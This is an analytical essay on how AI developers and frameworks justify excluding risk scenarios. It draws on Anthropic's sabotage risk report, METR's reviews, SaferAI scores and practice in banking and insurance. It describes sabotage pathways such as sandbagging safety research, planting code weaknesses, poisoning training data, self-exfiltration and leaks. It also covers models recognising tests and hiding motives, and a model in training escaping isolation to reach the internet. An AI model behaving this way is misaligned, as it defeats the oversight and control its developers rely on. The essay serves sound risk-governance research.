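Leaks are probably much rarer in ordinary work than in scenarios built to provoke them, but Anthropic acknowledged that its methods were far from ruling out rare behaviour of this kind. Evidence about what a model would do also goes out of date whenever the developer retrains the model. Anthropic exempted only small "patch" runs, which use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and aren't expected to change the model's alignment.

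A developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks the ability to cause harm may also lose much of its argument about the model's motives, because evidence about motives depends on evidence about ability. Anthropic trusted its tests of Opus 4's goals partly because it thought the model was too weak to deceive the testers. It therefore said that the tests' conclusions would come into question if a new model's reasoning had improved by as much as three months of progress at the early-2025 rate.

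Claiming that a pathway adds little harm requires an estimate of how much harm would occur without the model. Anthropic noted, for instance, that a weakness planted in its code would have to make a large difference beyond the flaws already there. This kind of argument can stop being valid because the world becomes safer. If engineers fix most of the existing flaws, a planted one matters more.

Developers also cite safeguards as a reason to exclude pathways, but a safeguard doesn't remove a pathway in the same way. If monitoring catches 99% of attempts, the pathway still belongs in the risk model, with a 1% failure rate for the monitoring.

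### How company frameworks explain what they leave out

Frontier safety frameworks seldom make any of these arguments for the risks they omit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks was 16%. The median was 10% on the criterion for clearly justifying and documenting exclusions, a score the scale defines as bare acknowledgement.

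| Company | Overall score | Covers the known risks | Justifies its exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 25% | 0% |
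| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 10% |

OpenAI scored best on exclusions because it publishes its criteria for including a risk and names the research categories it doesn't yet track. Stelling and colleagues object that OpenAI doesn't explain why the excluded categories fail its criteria. That objection seems a little harsh for nuclear weapons, since OpenAI cited the difficulty of getting fissile material, but it is fair for persuasion. They also give OpenAI too much credit by saying it tracks long-range autonomy and sandbagging, which its framework lists only as research categories.

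Cohere, which makes AI models for businesses, excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and risks from autonomy and self-replication, because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This reason fits none of the three grounds. It also doesn't support the exclusion, because immature research leaves the size of a risk uncertain and gives no reason to think the risk is small. Still, critics can respond to Cohere's stated reason, while five companies scored zero.

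Google DeepMind's score of 10% is hard to understand. A company can satisfy the criterion without justifying any exclusions if it covers all the main risk domains and breaks loss of control into parts. Stelling and colleagues say that Google DeepMind is the only company to cover all four domains they suggest, and praise it for separating out one part of loss of control. They may have thought one part was too few. The score doesn't show that Google DeepMind omits more than its competitors.

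A company can't give a reason for excluding a risk that it never thought of. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for unknown risks before release, and none scored above 10%. Some did better on monitoring for new risks after release, where Meta scored 63%. Monitoring could work for a new type of fraud, which would show up in usage records, but it would be much less useful against a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

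The study scores documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company could have a careful internal list of rejected pathways and score zero because it never published the list. The criteria measure whether a commitment exists, so a badly designed process can earn the same score as a good one.

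The scoring also involved judgement. One researcher made the first assessment for most of the criteria, and two others reviewed the scores. The team adapted its criteria from an earlier framework and chose the weights. The exclusions criterion makes up only 5% of the overall score. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The differences between scores of 0% and 10% are too small to mean much, but the general finding that companies rarely explain their exclusions seems solid.

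Several of the scores are now out of date because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since the assessment. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI (2026) added its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May but said the foundation of its approach remained the Preparedness Framework, which it is now rewriting.

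### Nine pathways to sabotage

A framework has to cover models that don't exist yet, so its reasons for excluding scenarios have to be general. A risk report covers a particular model, so it can state what that model failed to do and what it can access. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report is the most useful example because it goes through its pathways one at a time and an outside reviewer gave an opinion on each.

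*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers what Anthropic calls sabotage risk, meaning misaligned actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It leaves out harm in which people's bad intentions play a central role, as well as milder faults such as flattery. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe the report as practice for obligations the company might have later, since Opus 4 hadn't reached the capability threshold that would have required one. They published it with an internal review and one by METR.

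In the table below, "would not" refers to Anthropic's evidence about the model's motives, and "cannot" refers to its evidence about the model's abilities. The words in brackets show how much weight Anthropic gave each reason.

| Pathway | Anthropic's verdict | Grounds | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across much safety research | Low | Would not (strong); little reliance on AI for this work (moderate); monitoring (weak) | Agrees; wants more attention to AI's influence on the direction of research |
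| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | Would not, monitoring (moderate) | Agrees; same concern, and no explanation of why this would be so complex |
| Weaknesses planted in code | Low | Would not, monitoring, security practices (moderate) | Agrees |
| Tampering with later models' training data | Low | Would not (strong); monitoring (moderate) | Agrees; no explanation of the complexity |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Low contribution to catastrophe, but the most likely to cause an incident | Would not (moderate); cannot, monitoring, security, leak investigations (weak) | Agrees |
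| Copying itself out and operating independently | Low | Detection (strong); would not, cannot, security, limited stakes (moderate) | Agrees |
| Running without authorisation inside the company | Low | Would not, cannot (moderate); monitoring, security (weak) | Agrees |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Low | Limited use there, would not, monitoring (moderate) | Agrees |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Low | Limited use there, would not (strong); monitoring (moderate) | Agrees |

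The model's apparent lack of dangerous goals is the only reason given at least moderate weight in every row. The main problem with reading the table as nine separate reassurances is that all nine verdicts become weaker if that evidence is wrong. METR's most important criticisms concern the same evidence. METR thought a model might have misaligned motives that never appear in its written reasoning, so finding none there proved less than Anthropic suggested. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 hadn't recognised its alignment tests. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, mainly because of the model's limited abilities and experience with its predecessors.

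The two complaints about complexity show that a stated reason can be incomplete. Anthropic rated targeted sabotage as highly complex, which made it seem beyond Opus 4, but didn't explain how it reached that rating. The difficulty also depends on the company's precautions. METR pointed out that without any, existing systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage. A reader who saw only "high complexity" might think the rating described the model's limits, when it largely reflects Anthropic's precautions.

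Anthropic also revised parts of its report in response to METR's questions. It had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave things out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones.

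In its review, METR could interview only one employee to check Anthropic's answers, and it couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessors. Anthropic checked the review before publication under a confidentiality agreement but made no changes. METR also saw the passages that Anthropic removed from the public report and judged the removals reasonable.

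### Pathways that nobody listed

Anthropic calls its nine pathways "sufficiently representative" but doesn't claim that they are complete. It means that a strong case against each one would give reasonably high assurance overall, because it expects most of the risk to pass through one of these nine intermediate outcomes or a similar one that the same grounds would cover. Rasmussen's team argued similarly in 1975 that any serious reactor accident had to involve melting fuel.

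The argument is weaker here, because no physical law limits AI catastrophes to the nine listed pathways. But Anthropic also argues, independently of the list, that a model that is bad at long tasks, can't hide what it is doing and has no stable dangerous goals probably won't succeed at unlisted kinds of sabotage either. This is more informative than leaving the risk from unlisted pathways at zero. METR accepted that low risk on the nine pathways indicated low sabotage risk overall.

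The general argument covers customers least well. A model that lacks the access to cause a particular harm at Anthropic may have it at a customer's company. Anthropic focused on its own offices because it expected its models to get powerful access there first, and discussed other AI developers and governments only briefly. Other customers can connect Claude to almost anything, and they don't always tell Anthropic what they have connected. Anthropic admitted it was less able to measure these risks, but said this wasn't a major reason for giving them lower priority.

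When Anthropic published the pilot in October 2025, it judged that the conclusions covered Opus 4.1 but had already expired for two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. During the later stages of METR's review, both newer models had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested, which Anthropic described as a warning about its assessment methods. Stating the expiry conditions in advance worked as intended, but it also meant that the nine-row analysis applied to models Anthropic was already replacing.

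### Reports and reviews in 2026

Anthropic followed the pilot with a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but named places where more analysis would help. Anthropic gave METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions. The revised version was not yet public at that point, but METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match it, and promised another review if any differences affected its opinion.

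METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI that automates research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument overlooks one pathway, a substantial acceleration of AI research before full automation. If AI tripled the speed of research while people still did some of the work, an argument that a model can't fully automate research would be correct but wouldn't cover this case. The omission is easy to make because a threshold at full automation draws attention to whether a model has crossed it, and away from what happens before that point.

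The reviewers also doubted evidence from a survey, because METR's own research had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. They noted that Anthropic's claims covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's November document *Managing frontier AI risk* organises its argument by stage of development, according to a summary in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). While a model is in training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it thinks alignment alone can't yet prevent harm. It relies more on alignment once employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. A safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards before each new stage.

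Relying more on a model's motives just as it gains the access to do damage creates some tension. OpenAI can reply that by then the model has finished its safety training and passed alignment tests, and that monitoring continues. That defence is reasonable if the tests are good, but it means that an error about motives would matter most in the decision to end isolation.

An incident on 20 September shows why a risk model should keep a pathway that safeguards are thought to close. A model in training gained limited internet access despite its isolation. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection. An analyst who had excluded internet access during training because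 models had none would have been wrong, whereas one who had estimated the probability that isolation fails and the probability that monitoring misses the failure could have used the incident to update both.

Layers of protection can stop harms nobody listed, but an argument built around them doesn't require a developer to show which pathways it considered and why it rejected some. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument is hard to defend without naming the dangers. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that new capabilities make it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which assessors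 from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR's finding about research acceleration suggests they should also ask which pathways are missing.

### Very unlikely, with no number

The leak pathway in Anthropic's pilot is hard to classify. Anthropic says that Opus 4, under typical instructions, is "very unlikely" to choose to leak information about wrongdoing it thinks it has found at a company like Anthropic. It also calls a leak the most likely of the nine pathways to lead to a significant incident. Both statements can be true, because the most likely of nine rare events can still be rare, but Anthropic gives no probability, and the two statements together don't give a reader even a rough chance per year.

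Anthropic gives five grounds for its treatment of the leak pathway, says how much weight each one carries, and lists findings that would change its mind. It keeps the pathway in its assessment as part of a risk that it calls very low but not negligible. Anthropic has described the pathway only in words, so the pathway would add nothing to a numerical total.

So a pathway can be excluded with a good reason but no number, or with only a label that looks like a reason. One way to tell the difference is to delete the words "very unlikely" and see whether any reasons remain. Anthropic's exclusion would still include claims about tests, motives and security, which METR could check and partly dispute. If a developer had listed leaks in a table with only "very unlikely" beside them, no reasons would remain, and the exclusion would be nearly as hard to challenge as one that was never stated.

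The missing number matters because "very unlikely" covers a wide range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the phrase for any probability up to 10%. If each of nine independent pathways had a 0.01% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 0.09%. At 1% each, it would be 8.6%. Both cases count as "very unlikely", but only the second exceeds the 0.4% that would have changed the regulator's decision in the earlier example.

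Anthropic said it didn't understand the pathways well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability. That is a good reason not to publish one, but an upper bound needs less agreement, and each author could have given a separate range without any consensus. One author, Fabien Roger, later urged SaferAI to ask experts directly for their overall estimate of cyber damage, and the same approach could work here.

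Without a number for the risk, METR's agreement with Anthropic is hard to interpret. Both called the risk very low, but the numbers they had in mind could have differed by a factor of a hundred. There were reasons to leave the number out. Opus 4 was below the threshold, so no decision depended on the pilot, and Anthropic had no numerical limit to compare a figure with. Readers might also have mistaken a published 0.01% for a measurement.

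## Who chooses the scenarios, and how convenient choices can be prevented

METR could check Anthropic's reasons for leaving scenarios out because Anthropic wrote them down. But a developer that gains from releasing a model usually also decides which scenarios to assess, and a good reason for leaving one out can also serve the developer's interests. Motivated selection means choosing scenarios because of the total risk estimate they produce. An analyst might do this deliberately, or might look harder for flaws in scenarios that push the estimate over a limit.

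Most gaps in risk models probably have more innocent causes than motivated selection. SaferAI was simplifying honestly when it built nine cyber models instead of 560, because 560 would have taken far too much work. Limited data can lead modellers to choose ransomware over espionage, since spies try to stay hidden. Teams may also reuse somebody else's list of attack types out of habit. Selection is motivated when the analyst would have chosen differently if they hadn't known or cared how the choice affected the total.

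### Why the finished model hides the motive

Analysts often exclude a scenario because it is implausible, duplicates another or is out of scope. These are legitimate reasons, but someone who wants a lower risk estimate can also use them to justify leaving scenarios out.

A hypothetical developer has a risk limit of 1% a year. Six scenarios plainly belong in its risk model and add up to 0.7%. Four more are borderline, at 0.2% each. One seems far-fetched, two resemble scenarios already in the model, and one arguably belongs to another team. Including one of the four brings the total to 0.9%, which allows the developer to release, but including two brings it to 1.1%, which doesn't.

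An analyst who decided each borderline case by tossing a coin would end up below the limit five times in 16 (31%), while one who wanted the release to go ahead would end up below it every time. In both cases, the published risk model would contain six or seven scenarios and a sensible sentence about each one left out.

A long series of risk totals would reveal more than a single one. If far more totals fell just below the limit than just above it, that would suggest developers were choosing scenarios to stay under the limit. But developers also add safeguards until they pass, which would produce the same pattern. Nobody can run this test on AI yet because developers don't publish such totals.

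### Incentives in both directions

British banks have a clear incentive to leave risks out of their models. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises them, a bank can use either a standard method or its own model to calculate the capital it must hold against trading losses. The standard method is simpler but typically requires more capital. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains from using its own model, and gains more if that model misses some risks.

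An AI developer facing a numerical limit would have even more at stake, because exceeding it would mean being refused permission instead of paying a somewhat larger bill. The temptation to choose convenient scenarios would be strongest when the total was close to the limit, which is also when a single scenario can decide the outcome.

Some organisations gain from a high estimate of total risk. A research group may find it easier to raise money to study a frightening risk, and a consultancy can sell more assessments. A developer may want its product to seem powerful, or may favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Any of them could inflate the total by modelling only the attacks that AI helps most and applying the result to a whole domain, or by counting overlapping scenarios separately.

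It is unknown whether anyone has done either in frontier AI. No case appears in the SaferAI and GovAI models, company frameworks or METR reviews, but such documents would rarely reveal one. Proof would probably have to come from internal messages or a whistleblower. The opportunity has also been limited so far, since developers mostly base release decisions on capability thresholds.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when its models were one level below the one that would have blocked their release. A sceptic might find the timing suspicious, but it can't show on its own that OpenAI's stated reasons weren't the real ones.

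### How five other industries divide the choice

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in five industries. In each, they found a deterministic part, which requires a system to withstand particular events however unlikely, and a probabilistic part, which estimates the likelihood of a wider range of events.

| Industry | Deterministic part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor must survive set accidents, such as a sudden loss of coolant while the most important backup fails | Frequencies for thousands of accident sequences |
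| Aviation | The aircraft must still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Hazards ranked by likelihood and severity |
| Banking | The bank calculates its losses in a recession or market crash that its supervisor has specified | Estimates of losses on ordinary and very bad days |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known software flaws, which largely ignore the chance of an attack | Simulations of yearly losses in money |
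| US Navy submarines | Engineers must prove that the hull stays watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding | Occasional estimates for new hazards, such as lithium-ion battery fires |

The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, is the strictest. It doesn't accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. It also separates design, control of materials, and construction and testing, so that inspectors can check each independently.

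Touzet and colleagues found that regulators often make risk modelling compulsory and that international bodies often write the standards for it. They also conclude that every industry mixes the two approaches. Cybersecurity is a weak example of this, since a severity score proves nothing about what a system can withstand. Their comparison shows that a company running a reactor or a large bank doesn't get to choose every scenario, but it doesn't measure how well the rules prevent convenient choices.

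They want AI regulation to include a deterministic part for harms so severe that their probability must be zero. They acknowledge that nobody can currently prove a zero probability for an AI model, because developers train models on data instead of designing them piece by piece. Taken literally, their proposal would block any model capable of such a harm until the research they call for succeeds.

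### Scenarios that a supervisor sets

In a bank stress test, a supervisor such as the US Federal Reserve describes a severe but plausible scenario, such as a recession, and requires banks to calculate their losses in it. A bank can't drop the scenario just because it dislikes the result, and the supervisor can compare results across banks that used the same scenario.

*Realistic Disaster Scenarios* (2016), from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, similarly defines the physical event in each compulsory scenario and maps the area it hits. But syndicates, the groups that underwrite the insurance, can still estimate different losses from the same event. Lloyd's recently removed the caps on liability losses from its aviation collision scenario and let syndicates use their own methods.

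A supervisor's list can also be out of date. Lloyd's 2015 scenarios apparently included no cyber event. Lloyd's added a major data breach in 2016, when such breaches were already well known.

Stress tests sometimes cover the wrong danger. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European stress test in July 2011, but governments had to rescue it that October. The test measured whether banks had enough capital, while Dexia's immediate problem was a loss of short-term funding.

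Touzet and colleagues think a fixed list of accidents won't work for advanced AI. General-purpose models can behave in too many ways, they may find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can directly test for a catastrophic loss of control. If the list were public, developers could also prepare thoroughly for the events on it and neglect others.

The EU's AI Office might struggle to write the list in any case. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter warned that nobody at the office had the job of tracking developments in frontier AI. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. The Future of Life Institute reproduces their statement with the chapter.

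A more limited use of supervisory scenarios looks practical now. A regulator could specify an event and test a developer's response to it, without anyone estimating how likely the event is. For example, it could ask each developer to show how quickly it would notice and stop a model in training that had reached the internet. The regulator could use OpenAI's response times in September's incident as a first benchmark.

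### Charging for what the model leaves out

UK rules require banks to look for risks that their trading models miss and to hold extra capital against them. Banks often measure trading risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95% of days. PwC's *Risks not in VaR (RNIV) and their role in market risk management* dates the requirement to 2010 and reports that these add-ons make up a material share of model-based capital at the banks that use them.

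Under a draft of the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market risk*, its statement of expectations for banks in 2027, banks search for missing risks at least every quarter, and the PRA can require them to add more. If a bank lacks the data for a normal calculation, it runs a stress test and holds at least enough capital to cover the resulting loss. Banks also can't assume that missing risks offset one another. Two missing risks of £30 million and £40 million count as £70 million, though a model that treated them as independent might combine them into about £50 million.

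In *Market risk* (2026), the version that takes effect in 2028, the Prudential Regulation Authority also expects each bank to have a single inventory of the assumptions and limitations that may affect its models, including constants that experts chose by judgement and data that stand in for something the bank couldn't measure. But this version requires extra capital only for missing risks that the bank itself assesses as material, which gives the bank back some discretion.

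Insurers can face a similar pressure without a special rule. They typically hold cautious amounts of capital against risks they regard as unquantifiable. Insurance Day's *Non modelled loss and cat modelling* notes that modelling such a risk can reduce the capital a firm has to hold and make it more competitive. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because an unquantified pathway adds nothing to its total risk estimate and modelling it can only raise that total.

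Holding more capital would not undo a pandemic, so an AI regulator would have to count omitted scenarios against the risk limit. In a hypothetical case, the limit is 1%, the modelled scenarios come to 0.7%, and the regulator adds 0.1% for each of five known pathways that have no estimate. The total is 1.2%, which exceeds the limit. If the developer then models three of the five and credibly finds a risk of 0.02% in each, the total falls to 0.96% and it can release the model, so it benefits from modelling pathways it had neglected.

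However, a developer will model the pathways it expects to look safe and leave the worst ones at the 0.1% charge, so the charge has to be higher than the risk from a typical neglected pathway. Bank supervisors can use market data to set such figures, but an AI regulator would largely be guessing. The charge also penalises honesty, because it applies only to the omissions a developer lists. It therefore works only if someone other than the developer can add to the list.

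### What insurers learned in 2011

When an earthquake struck Tohoku, Japan, in March 2011, insurers had well-established models of Japanese earthquakes. But Latchman (2014), writing for the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, recalls that none of the widely available commercial models included the tsunami that the earthquake caused. Floods in Thailand the same year also caused large losses, and no commercial model covered them.

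According to Carrier Management (2014), the Association of British Insurers responded with a guide to help companies explicitly identify non-modelled risks and include them in their models. Insurance Business' *LMA unveils new catastrophe modelling guide* describes a Lloyd's Market Association guide that traces non-modelled losses to missing regions or perils, risks that a model doesn't consider, and insured property missing from the data. Lloyd's also has its syndicates complete a "Model Completeness Questionnaire".

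Guidance of this kind helps when people overlook scenarios out of habit or for lack of data, because they can learn from it where others have found gaps. It does little against motivated selection, since a firm that doesn't want to find a gap can follow it half-heartedly.

The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Return Guidelines* (2018) suggest a firmer safeguard: basing some limits on an insurer's total exposure instead of its modelled losses. An insurer with 1,000 policies on one stretch of coast, each with a maximum payout of $1 million, can't lose more than $1 billion there in one event, whether the cause is an earthquake, a tsunami or something nobody has modelled.

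An AI developer can limit exposure by restricting what a model can reach. A model with no internet access and no permission to change important code has fewer ways to do harm, including ways that nobody listed. This may be the most useful idea AI developers can take from insurance, since it requires neither loss data nor a good list of scenarios. But it protects them less completely than a maximum payout protects an insurer, because no contract caps the damage from a stolen model or an engineered virus, and restrictions can fail, as OpenAI's did.

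### Registers, fixed criteria and outside additions

A published list of excluded scenarios would give critics something to dispute. It would need more than a reason for each exclusion, because the usual reasons are easy to write. Each reason could also carry an obligation.

| Stated reason | Legitimate example | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible | Hobbyists lack the skill to sabotage a power grid | An upper bound on the probability, and the new capability that would raise it |
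| Duplicate | Ten ransomware attacks differ only in small ways | The modelled scenario that covers them, and an adjustment to the total for the other nine |
| Out of scope | A model of weapons risk leaves out job losses | The name of whoever does assess that risk |

The obligation for duplicates affects the risk calculation most, because removing near-copies of a scenario without scaling up the one that remains can leave out most of the risk.

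The PRA's inventory is a precedent, although banks give it to managers and supervisors and don't have to publish it. A fully public register for AI could be dangerous if it described feasible attacks that nobody had prepared for. Developers could publish the general entries and give the details to a regulator or reviewer, much as Anthropic showed METR the passages it had removed from its public risk report. Whoever writes the register could still leave a pathway out.

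Fixing the selection criteria before anyone knows the results makes the criteria harder to adjust afterwards. Medicine has tried this. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials with funding from one US government institute. Of those published before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main outcome in advance, 57% reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of those published later. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but the freedom to choose outcomes afterwards probably inflated the earlier figure.

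Criteria set in advance would constrain an AI developer less than they constrain medical researchers, because a rule against "unrealistic" scenarios is more open to interpretation than a medical outcome such as "deaths within five years". Developers also have a fair idea of a new model's strengths before formal testing starts. Fixing the criteria before training ends would help, as would having two people apply them separately to the same long list of scenarios and publishing how often they disagreed. Frequent disagreement would show that the criteria weren't really determining the choice.

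Outside experts can supply scenarios that a developer has missed or avoided, if they have the right to add them. METR did this informally when it pointed out the pathway missing from Anthropic's argument about automated research. A formal right would require the developer either to estimate the added scenario or to explain in the register why it had not. But reviewers may have their own reasons to want a high or low total, and an unlimited right could leave a safety team with more far-fetched requests than it could handle. Giving each of several reviewers a small quota, perhaps three scenarios, would make them choose the ones they considered most important.

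### What the EU Code requires

The Code of Practice already contains parts of these remedies. For each systemic risk it identifies, a company must develop scenarios that are "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The Code sets no minimum and has no test of completeness. The company then builds on these scenarios to model the risk, using methods that are at least state of the art, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

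Before putting a model on the market, the company describes this work in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must cover how the company identified risks, what its risk modelling found, and what it assumed about how people will use the model. The Code doesn't explicitly require the report to include scenarios the company considered and rejected. But companies must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and supply them on request. The AI Office could reasonably argue that dropping a major scenario is such a decision, but it would have to know enough to request that information.

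The public will see less, because companies only have to publish summaries with high-level descriptions of the results, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Code comes closest to addressing motivated selection in its section on risk culture. It suggests that one sign of a healthy culture is that staff have the incentives and independence to assess risks without bias. One way a large company can comply is to have risk management supported and monitored by an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. This separation is useful, but the executive still works for a company that wants to release the model.

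Companies must also apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to show a model's full ability. A company could also use it to cover missing scenarios, as the bank add-on does. But the company chooses the size of the margin, so it could make a risk look acceptable by setting a small margin instead of choosing convenient scenarios.

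The Code's strongest provisions are those on reopening old decisions. In its Model Report, a company must list foreseeable conditions under which the report's justification would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. Other grounds for an update include new capabilities or tools, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss. The incident can involve a similar model from another company, so one developer's containment failure can require its competitors to re-examine their own reasoning. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

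These triggers apply to the overall case for a model, and the company largely judges whether one has occurred. A trigger attached to each exclusion would be harder to miss. For example, SaferAI excluded hobbyist attacks on infrastructure. If it had written "reopen when a released model can exploit unknown flaws without expert direction" beside that exclusion, the release of Astra would have met the condition.

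### Without decades of losses

Supervisors need loss data to decide how severe a stress scenario should be or how large an add-on to charge. An AI regulator that copied either remedy today would have to set the figures by judgement, and developers could dispute every one. Registers, fixed criteria, outside additions and triggers require only a record of who decided what, and when. Developers can start keeping that record now. They should probably do so before anyone adopts a numerical limit, because they will have more incentive to shape the list of scenarios once a release depends on the total staying within that limit.

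Outside reviewers should write their own lists before they see the developer's, and the developer should commit to the combined list before it has any estimates to react to.

Even with a perfect list of scenarios, the estimates would be open to the same pressure. If the developer with four borderline scenarios at 0.2% each had to keep them all, its total would be 1.5%. But it could then lower each of those estimates to 0.05%, which would bring the total down to 0.9% and let it pass. People who gain from the release should therefore not estimate the risk from disputed scenarios.
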